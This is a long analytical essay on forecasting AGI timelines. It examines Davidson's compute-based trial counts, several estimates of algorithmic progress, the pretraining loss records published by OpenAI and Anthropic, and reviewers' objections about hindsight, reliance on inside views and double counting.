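Another option is to train on text that AI systems write. Banko and Brill tried an early version, in which a committee of programs labeled new examples. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9% as they added more machine-labeled examples. Fully correct labels gave 98.8%. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) similarly objects that modern synthetic text is less varied than human writing and hard to check outside narrow fields. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic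 text promising where checking is easy.

A reinforcement-learning environment is a task with an automatic way to score attempts, such as a piece of faulty software with tests that a correct repair will pass. The model generates attempts and learns from the ones that score well. By January 2026 start-ups were building environments for AI developers, and Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at such companies and at AI laboratories for a guide to the subject. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* treats these automatic checkers as a new source of data, comparable to ImageNet and the web. This extends Wissner-Gross's argument to the reasoning models of the mid-2020s. Compute produces the attempts, but people must supply varied tasks and reliable scoring, and a shortage of these could slow progress even if compute is plentiful.

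### Counting trials in data

A data-based forecast could treat each 1% rise in the size of the largest training dataset as a trial. If developers always followed Hoffmann's rule, the dataset would double once for every two doublings of compute. That would halve the number of past trials, the number of expected future trials and the initial estimate of how many trials AGI needs, so the forecast would match one based on compute. The two forecasts would differ only if data grew unusually fast or slowly for the compute available.

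Historically, dataset size and compute would have given very different measures of progress. Google's 2005 translation system used 1.8 trillion tokens, six times as many as GPT-3 trained on fifteen years later. GPT-3 would therefore add no trials to a count of the largest text datasets, even though it was far more general. It did vastly more computation on each token, which a count of tokens ignores.

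No existing series on dataset size could replace the one for compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the growth rate of datasets from about 80 language models published since 2010, which leaves out most of the history of AI. Many early programs had no training data, and later ones learned from words, pictures or games, which have no common unit. Some developers have also stopped disclosing dataset sizes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Google did with Gemini Ultra.

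Data quality is even harder to measure. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a network trained on a dataset of 3 billion images did better than one trained on a dataset of 300 million, even before either had repeated any images. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement in AI methods to better data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress include these gains. A count of tokens would miss them, and Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted measure of quality that could correct the count.

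A further problem is how to count self-generated data, such as AlphaZero's games against itself. A forecaster could put AlphaZero's dataset at zero games or at millions, and the second figure would mostly measure how much compute DeepMind had used.

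## The case that better algorithms set the pace

DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed its earlier model Gopher with about the same compute because DeepMind struck a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for improvements like this, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute. The term covers new network designs and better training procedures, and most measurements also include better data. If these improvements contribute more to AI progress than growth in compute does, a forecaster who tracks compute is following the less important input.

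### Measuring the savings

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some test score and a new method needs 10^21. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually uses multiplied by this gain, which is the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

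An early survey, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), covered logic problems, board games, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, optimisation and machine learning. In most of them, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as faster hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, roughly half of them from hardware. Grace noticed some of the domains because their software had improved so much, so the survey probably overstates the contribution of algorithms.

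The 44-fold saving that Davidson used to set his exchange rate comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) at OpenAI. They looked for later networks that matched AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet and compared the compute used to train each one. The saving took seven years, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. This measurement is simple and hard to dispute, but it concerns a level of performance that researchers had already reached in 2012. It doesn't measure how much improvements in algorithms helped with tasks that no network of 2012 could do.

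*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, mostly at Epoch AI, analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold reduction. The compute used to train models grew about 10-million-fold over a similar period, so it contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

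The effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate because newer models usually have both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000-fold saving by about a factor of ten.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to hold one capability fixed for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores using the formula

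score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can then be compared even if nobody gave them the same test.

They next related capability to training compute, F, with the formula

capability = k × ln F + q

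where q is the quality of the model's algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. Keeping capability constant while q rises by 0.297 means that ln F can fall by 0.297/0.168, and

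exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

This figure is very uncertain because it depends on k. The first two LLaMA generations give fivefold and fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range is from no saving to fiftyfold. The estimate rises to ninefold if we follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

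In the same data, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by about 0.3 with compute held constant. Algorithms therefore account for slightly more than half of the improvement and compute for the rest. The shares are similar despite a sixfold annual reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, because developers were also increasing compute quickly.

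### Catching up with an earlier model

In a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher estimated much faster compute savings of 16- to 60-fold a year. He measured what he called catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute later models need to match a given capability falls after some model first reaches it.

One objection is that the estimate relies on inefficient models such as Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. If the first model to reach a level of performance used four times as much compute as the methods of the day required, a later 16-fold reduction in compute includes a fourfold reduction from avoiding that waste. Developers who are catching up can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The compute counted for the new model then leaves out the compute that went into the stronger one. Ho and colleagues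 excluded distilled models for a similar reason.

Catch-up progress affects how quickly a capability spreads once it exists. It is a poor guide to when AGI will first arrive, because the first developer to build it will have no stronger model to copy.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the newer components saved less than twofold. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold saving over the language models of the early 2010s. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

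Most of the missing compute savings seem to appear only in larger models. The older models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time while updating a limited memory. The transformer, which replaced them, can look back directly at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

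A little algebra explains why the advantage grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for an LSTM and as C^−b for a transformer, with b larger than a. If a transformer uses compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a) to match it. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is therefore

gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 25% larger than a, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain 5.6 times larger, even if no one invents anything new.

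Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable 2023 model. At that scale, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, and dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann recommended reduces it another 3.7-fold. All the other improvements together add a 2.6-fold reduction. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

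The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the result. An LSTM tuned as carefully as modern transformers might also do better than those tested. But the experiments measured the growing gap directly at small scale, and that gap challenges the usual description of algorithmic progress as a steady yearly rate.

In one example, they assume that mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of the network for each token, are twice as compute-efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. If developers keep training such models with more compute, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays the same. Someone who uses the LSTM as a baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even if developers had only increased compute.

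This finding implies that compute deserves some of the credit given to algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for the same period. The much larger savings at the frontier required developers to increase compute as well.

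*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines how much this distorts measurements inside AI companies. In its example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company calculates a roughly 3.3-fold reduction in the compute required. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead test the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the reduction is 2.5-fold.

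The numbers are invented, but the difference is small because compute rose only threefold between the two models. A company that updates its baseline this often avoids most of the exaggeration that comes from using an LSTM as the baseline in 2023. Davidson therefore expects companies' own estimates to be only slightly too high, though he is guessing how they calculate them.

### Better data or better models

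Another experiment separated the effects of data and model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

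Patel and Han don't conclude that model research was unimportant. Many inventions of those years made it possible to train large networks without training becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their experiment couldn't detect that benefit because training runs of 10^19 FLOP don't have these problems. They also suspect that large models gain less than small ones from carefully selected text, because the large ones have enough capacity to learn from messier text.

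The table gives the main estimates as doublings of effective compute per year. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings.

| Study | Capability held fixed | Period | Saving per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's ImageNet score | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
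| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy tests, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Position on a scale built from 38 tests | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 |

Only the last estimate exceeds two doublings a year. It is also the most uncertain, but it has the important advantage of covering recent models and a broad range of abilities. The others provide little evidence about the training that turned language models into reasoning models from 2024 on.

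### OpenAI's pretraining record

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the effect of algorithms from published models. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some of the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. He gives results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data.

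The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss on this text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

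Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record of pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under ordinary scaling, the decline should slow, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

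OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. The improvement therefore isn't clear evidence of a sudden burst of algorithmic progress. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. By March 2026 it had fixed the problem, and it could then apply two years of accumulated research all at once. It also had far more compute than its earlier training runs had used, so it could increase their size several times in quick succession. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for this, since a very large training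 run takes three or four months.

The individual scores fit this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on the pretraining score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released nearly three years earlier. The sevenfold acceleration therefore starts from an unusually slow period. Under the same scaling formula as before, the speed at which loss falls is proportional to how many times effective compute doubles each year. A sevenfold acceleration from the normal two doublings a year would require at least fourteen, or more than a 16,000-fold increase every year. But if OpenAI's pretraining had been gaining only a third of a doubling a year, the same acceleration would bring it to a little over two.

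The measurements may also be flawed. With GPT-4o, OpenAI began dividing text into longer tokens, which are harder to predict, and it is unclear whether OpenAI adjusted the scores for this. If it didn't, the scores understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small.

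Indices based on ability tests show no similar break in 2026. In December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, and that this could hide an improvement in pretraining. They present this only as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If gw is right, the record is weaker evidence that algorithmic research is accelerating, but it still shows that methods matter. OpenAI had the compute for larger runs, but its pretraining was limited by its knowledge of how to train large models until its researchers solved the problems with its training.

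### Similar loss, different capability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. His co-founder Sam McCandlish added on social media that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

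Kaplan gave several examples of models with similar loss but very different capability. The table shows their scores from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index that Epoch AI built with Ho's method. Each company measures loss on its own code, so loss figures can't be compared between the two companies.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
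|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a much larger model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

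However, similar pretraining loss doesn't mean similar total compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute because the model generates many attempts at each task, and reasoning models use more each time they answer a question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made models substantially more expensive to run. The examples show that pretraining is an incomplete measure of capability. To show that algorithms dominated, Kaplan would also have to publish how much compute the companies spent on the second stage.

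Records of capability over time support him better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same change in training later. If so, adopting one new method roughly doubled each company's rate of progress. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

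### Compute as an input to better algorithms

These savings are compatible with the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress, because researchers find most better algorithms by experiment, and experiments on neural networks need compute. Moravec made a similar argument in the 1970s, when a single test of a vision program could take days. Kaplan, who claims that algorithms dominated recent progress, also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

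Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look mediocre in a small experiment, and some methods might do worse than existing ones until developers train very large models with them. A researcher with little compute would reject an idea that a laboratory with more would find valuable. This would make compute necessary for discovering better algorithms as well as for benefiting from them.

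The transformer is a useful test of this argument because it accounts for most of the compute saving that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. They estimate that it already had a 77-fold advantage over an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so its value was visible long before developers scaled it up. Its inventors at Google trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which a university laboratory could easily have afforded even in 2017. More compute made the transformer far more useful, but a shortage of compute probably didn't delay its discovery by much.

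*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required was doubling every year. Yet about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Compute therefore limits some algorithmic research, and its importance seems to be growing, but many useful ideas have needed little compute to test.

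Even where experiments need a lot of compute, that is a reason to count all the compute researchers use, whereas Davidson's trials count only the largest training run. His count would rise if a laboratory trained a slightly larger model with last year's methods, but not if it used ten times as much compute on small experiments and found a better algorithm.

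## The objection that compute trials bring in an inside view

Davidson bars his isolated forecaster from using the achievements of AI research, estimates of how much computation AGI requires, comparisons with the brain, or even the observation that current systems are too weak for AGI to arrive within two years. Yet his compute count starts from Sutton's bitter lesson and OpenAI's scaling laws. It also relies on an ImageNet study for X, the exchange rate between research and compute, and on an estimate of the brain's computing power for its late start.

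Davidson concedes most of this in his footnotes. He describes the premise that compute drives progress as "extending the stock of knowledge" available to the forecaster. He says that using the ImageNet study is "not strictly allowed from the perspective of this project", but that he uses it only as a light guide to X, not to predict a date for AGI. In both cases he imagines that someone gives the isolated person an extra fact.

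He had already done this when counting calendar years. In 1956 AI was a new branch of computer science that might have been a fad, so he lets the forecaster know that it would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim. But there is no obvious limit on which facts the forecaster can be given. They could also include GPT-3's test scores, and the forecast would then already contain the evidence that readers are supposed to add later.

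The objection is that Davidson chose compute with hindsight, took parameters from inside views, and picked a unit whose fast growth raises the forecast. A further charge is that a reader who combines his result with a forecast based on the brain counts some evidence twice.

### Choosing the unit with hindsight

A forecaster in 1956 could have named many inputs that might matter, such as researchers, money, computer memory or theories of reasoning. Sutton singles out computation by looking back at which chess, Go, speech and vision programs succeeded, which he could not have done if the field had stalled in 1970. A forecaster who is told that compute drives AI progress therefore also learns that AI has progressed.

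A defender can point out that Moravec argued for computing power in 1976, when AI had few successes. This shows that someone could reach the idea without knowing about deep learning. It doesn't show that an impartial forecaster would have given it a third of the weight, since McCarthy and most of Moravec's other colleagues disagreed with him. Moravec also tracked a different quantity. He looked at the power of the machines researchers used and expected AI to arrive only once powerful machines were cheap, while Davidson counts the compute used to train the single largest system. Deep Blue, one of Moravec's best examples, relied little on training.

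One way to correct for hindsight is to extend one of Davidson's own rules. He says forecasters should ignore the failure to build AGI by 2020 when they set the initial weight on each way of counting, because a later step accounts for it. By the same reasoning, they should ignore the success of deep learning, which they aren't supposed to know about. If we lower the initial weight on compute from 30% to 10% and divide the difference equally between calendar years and researcher-years, his central forecast for 2036 falls from a little over 7% to just under 6%.

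A better defence is that every unit depends on an assumption about what drives progress. Counting calendar years means assuming that AI research grows at about the rate of a typical field and that each year of it has the same chance of success. Even then, Davidson doesn't count years in which nobody does any research, so he too assumes that effort matters. Ignoring the amount of effort would mean treating a year with ten researchers like a year with 20,000, which is also an assumption about how AI progresses, and a less plausible one.

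Calendar years still have an advantage, because historians can find out how many years other technologies took to develop. Davidson's reviewers suggested further classes to compare with AGI, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, hard business problems, and the gap between conceiving a technology and building it. None of these has a useful record of the computation it took. A forecaster who counts compute instead of years therefore needs a theory to convert the evidence from past projects into a first-trial probability.

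The first compute trial shows how much the method depends on theory. In that trial, spending on computation rises from $1 to $1.01 at 1956 prices. A reader of Epoch AI's explainer on LessWrong objected that it makes no sense to treat a "first trial" as a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability. When the trials are calendar years, we can at least ask how often a new field achieves its aim in its first year. We have no historical record of what an extra cent of computing was likely to achieve.

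### Parameters from inside views

Davidson explicitly allows the forecaster to know how much compute AI developers have used. This justifies counting the 59 doublings between 1956 and 2020, but not his figure for how many doublings would initially have given even odds of AGI. To justify that figure, he needs either X or an estimate of how much compute AGI requires. He needs another such estimate to justify a late start.

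Even the amount of compute is some evidence of what AI has achieved, because companies spend more on training when earlier systems have impressed them. Davidson makes a similar point that growth in the number of researchers is evidence of progress, which his model doesn't take into account. A forecaster who learned how steeply spending on the largest systems had risen could infer that AI was making progress.

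The ImageNet study has little effect on the forecast. Suppose the forecaster has never heard of it and considers values of 1, 5 and 10 for X equally likely. Averaged over the two spending cases, these values give forecasts of about 17%, 10% and 6%. The chances of reaching 2020 without AGI are 24%, 61% and 75% respectively. Since AGI had not arrived by then, the higher values of X get more weight, and the combined forecast is about 9%, close to the 9.5% Davidson gets using 5 alone.

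However, those three values are already a narrow choice. At X = 50, where one doubling of research is worth fifty doublings of compute, the forecast falls below 2%. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI research would have little reason to rule out X = 50.

The brain estimate has a larger effect. Both the compute count and Davidson's alternative start date of 2000 for the other two units depend on it. With optimistic assumptions about the growth of AI research, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the researcher-year forecast from 15% to 25%. A skeptic who rejects the brain estimate should therefore also reject part of the case for high researcher-year forecasts.

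### Yudkowsky against forecasts based on the brain

Yudkowsky criticized such estimates in his 2021 essay on biology-inspired forecasts, mainly in response to Cotra's report. He argued that brains and AI systems use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses tells us almost nothing about how much an AI system needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but this does not imply that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Estimates based on evolution have the same problem, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of minds, and engineers who have some may need far less computation.

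The comparison with watts is somewhat unfair. Computation is closer than electrical power to what a mind does, and Moravec's estimate at least compared nerve tissue with programs that do similar work. But his estimate concerns the computing power needed to run a mind, which may differ greatly from the amount needed to create one. Davidson's lifetime figure multiplies the brain's speed by thirty years, which assumes that a child's learning and a network's training make similar use of each operation. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against that step.

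If we accept the argument, only the exchange-rate method remains of Davidson's four compute methods, and his compute estimate falls from 15% to 9.5%. This is odd because Yudkowsky didn't think that weak biological estimates were a reason to expect AGI later. The forecast falls because, without a minimum set by the brain, the failures of earlier systems count against AGI.

### Choosing a unit that grows fast

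An input that grows quickly supplies many trials, so choosing one can raise the forecast even if it has little to do with AI. Suppose an input grows steadily at r times the rate of typical research effort. With Davidson's 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then

16r/(299 + 80r)

This gives a chance of 4.2% for typical research, where r is 1, and 8% for AI research, where r is about 2.5. As r increases without limit, the chance approaches 20%. A forecast above 20% would require an input whose growth speeds up, a higher chance of success per trial, or a later start.

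Davidson's sources for the growth of AI research show how much this choice matters. Their growth rates range from 3% a year, in one count of recent publications, to 21%, in attendance at large conferences. The corresponding forecasts range from 3.2% to 11%. He uses a figure near the middle.

His switch from counting price falls to counting the largest training run had a similar effect. The change makes sense if computation is what matters, since a developer can get more of it through lower prices or larger budgets, but it roughly doubled the estimate. With X = 5, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 5% when only price falls count and 7% to 12% when spending counts too.

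Davidson chose compute because he thought it might cause progress, which is a better reason than its fast growth. But the two reasons are hard to separate, since by his account compute could have driven recent progress mainly because it grew so fast. If the number of researchers had risen rapidly while computers barely improved, observers might have credited researchers instead. A forecaster who looks for the cause of recent progress will tend to find inputs that have grown quickly, and may then project that growth too far.

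Davidson adjusts the weights to account for the absence of AGI by 2020, which is a partial safeguard. The adjustment penalises fast growth when the count starts in 1956, but does little when the count starts late.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Davidson advises readers who find Cotra's 2020 report convincing to move from his forecast towards its somewhat higher probabilities. But his forecast already contains part of her evidence. He takes his estimate of evolution's compute, his price history, his price projection and his $100 billion spending case from her draft, and both use Carlsmith's work on the brain. If her projection of prices is wrong, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

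The size of the double-counting error depends on how a reader combines Davidson's forecast with evidence from the brain. A reader might decide that this evidence triples the odds of AGI by 2036, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's 7.5%, they reach 19.6%. If they first remove the biological quantities from his forecast, they start from 5.8% and reach 15.6%, so double counting adds four percentage points. If they instead take a simple average of his forecast and a brain-based forecast of 20%, it adds only about one point.

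Cotra also gave less weight than Davidson does to the two comparisons he borrows. She gave 5% to the compute of a human lifetime and 10% to that of evolution, while he gives them 10% and 15% in his central calculation. She preferred estimates of how much training a brain-sized neural network would need.

### The forecast without the suspect inputs

Davidson limits this problem by giving compute only part of the weight, and none in his low estimate. But most of compute's weight goes to versions that use biology. In his central estimate, the exchange-rate method gets only 5 of compute's 30 percentage points.

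The table shows how much the results depend on these choices. The middle column removes the biological quantities by moving all the compute weight to the exchange-rate method, with X = 5, and starting every count in 1956. The last column drops compute and divides its weight between calendar years and researcher-years in proportion to their existing weights. Both columns adjust the weights for the absence of AGI by 2020, as Davidson does.

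| Estimate for AGI by 2036 | Davidson's inputs | No biological quantities | No compute count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Central | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| High | 18% | 12% | 10% |

Removing everything suspect lowers the central forecast by about a third. Most of that drop comes from removing the biological quantities, and the remaining compute count adds less than one percentage point to a forecast made without it. So the result would have changed little if the only inside view Davidson had admitted were that compute drives progress, with X to convert it. The objection weakens his high estimate more, which relies heavily on late starts for all three units.

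### The academic reviews

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and Hanson. Several of their points are relevant to compute, though none of the reviews is mainly about it.

Hájek and Strasser objected to the precision of Davidson's numbers and suggested a way to choose the number of virtual successes. If AGI closely resembles one class of similarly difficult projects, we can be confident about how hard it is, and failures should change our estimate slowly. They should change it faster if AGI loosely resembles several different classes. Compute has no reference class of its own, which favours the faster change. Using half a virtual success instead of one makes the estimate change faster, and cuts Davidson's highest compute forecast with a 1956 start from 22% to 13%.

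In his reply, Davidson discussed whether it makes sense to treat AI research as repeated trials with a constant chance of success. One of his answers is to start counting trials only once success has become possible. If the trials are calendar years, this could mean starting in 1966. If they are measured in compute, he needs to estimate how much computation makes AGI possible, and he bases that estimate on the brain. With compute, this defence of the trial method therefore relies on an inside view.

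He also argues that, given the same beliefs about AGI's difficulty, other reasonable probability distributions would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. The compute results are consistent with this. Counting from 10^21 FLOP, the trial formula with evolution's compute gives 17%, while spreading the probability evenly gives 22%. Changing the start date or the assumed difficulty can change the forecast more than changing the distribution does.

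Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that Davidson had kept finding new factors the longer he thought, such as researcher-years and computing power, and that ten smart people would find more. This supports the charge of hindsight, because the three units are the ones that occurred to Davidson in 2020, and there is no deeper justification for weighting them equally. Davidson agreed that he had probably missed some considerations and that readers should treat his result as one perspective.

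Halpern objected mainly to combining everything into one probability. With a single number, we can't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. He preferred to keep several probability distributions, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one.

Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest analysis, and gave an example in which maximising expected value and minimising the worst regret lead to different choices. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away in four of five equally weighted distributions and near in the fifth. Investing has an average value of 3/5, which is less than 1, so a person who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But not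 investing risks a regret of 2, while investing risks a regret of at most 1, so a person who minimises the worst regret invests.

The choice of unit would matter more under Halpern's approach. If only the compute count implied that AGI was near, averaging would reduce its effect, but a rule meant to limit regret could let it determine the decision. A forecaster who chose compute because it grows fast would then influence policy more than they would under averaging.

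Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins with a complaint about how authors present mathematical arguments. In an ideal paper, he wrote, the abstract and introduction state the assumptions, so a reader who trusts the calculations can skip the rest. In other papers, the reader has to search the whole text for the assumptions. His complaint applies well to the published compute forecast. Davidson's summary says that he considers only the inputs to AI research and the failure to build AGI, but his admission that the estimate of X isn't strictly allowed is in the 86th of 187 footnotes.

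### Kokotajlo on the term "outside view"

People may disagree about whether Davidson's compute count is an outside view partly because the term is vague. In his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term. He had heard people apply it to forecasting from the frequency of similar events, extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and stating an intuitive prior. People had described Cotra's model both as an outside view and as an inside view.

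Kokotajlo worried that people use the evidence for one forecasting method to justify another. Research supports forecasting from the frequency of similar events when good comparisons exist, but it doesn't automatically support everything else people call an outside view. He suggested naming the actual method so that others can ask whether it works for the question.

In Kokotajlo's terms, Davidson's calendar-year forecast uses the frequency of similar events, though the examples are few and their relevance is uncertain. His compute forecast extrapolates a trend and adds an argument for choosing that trend, a combination that Kokotajlo had heard people call an inside view. Davidson's overall 8% averages different methods. The record of past technologies directly supports only the calendar-year forecast. To justify the compute forecast, Davidson needs evidence that more computation has brought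 progress in AI.

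## How much computation AI research had from the 1950s to the 2000s

To test whether computation has brought progress in AI, we first need to know how much of it AI researchers had. No laboratory kept a running total, so we have to infer it from computer prices, descriptions of the machines AI groups used, and estimates of the compute behind a few dozen well-known programs. From this evidence, we can count the doublings of compute since the 1950s to within about a dozen, but we know much less about when they happened.

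### The price of a computation

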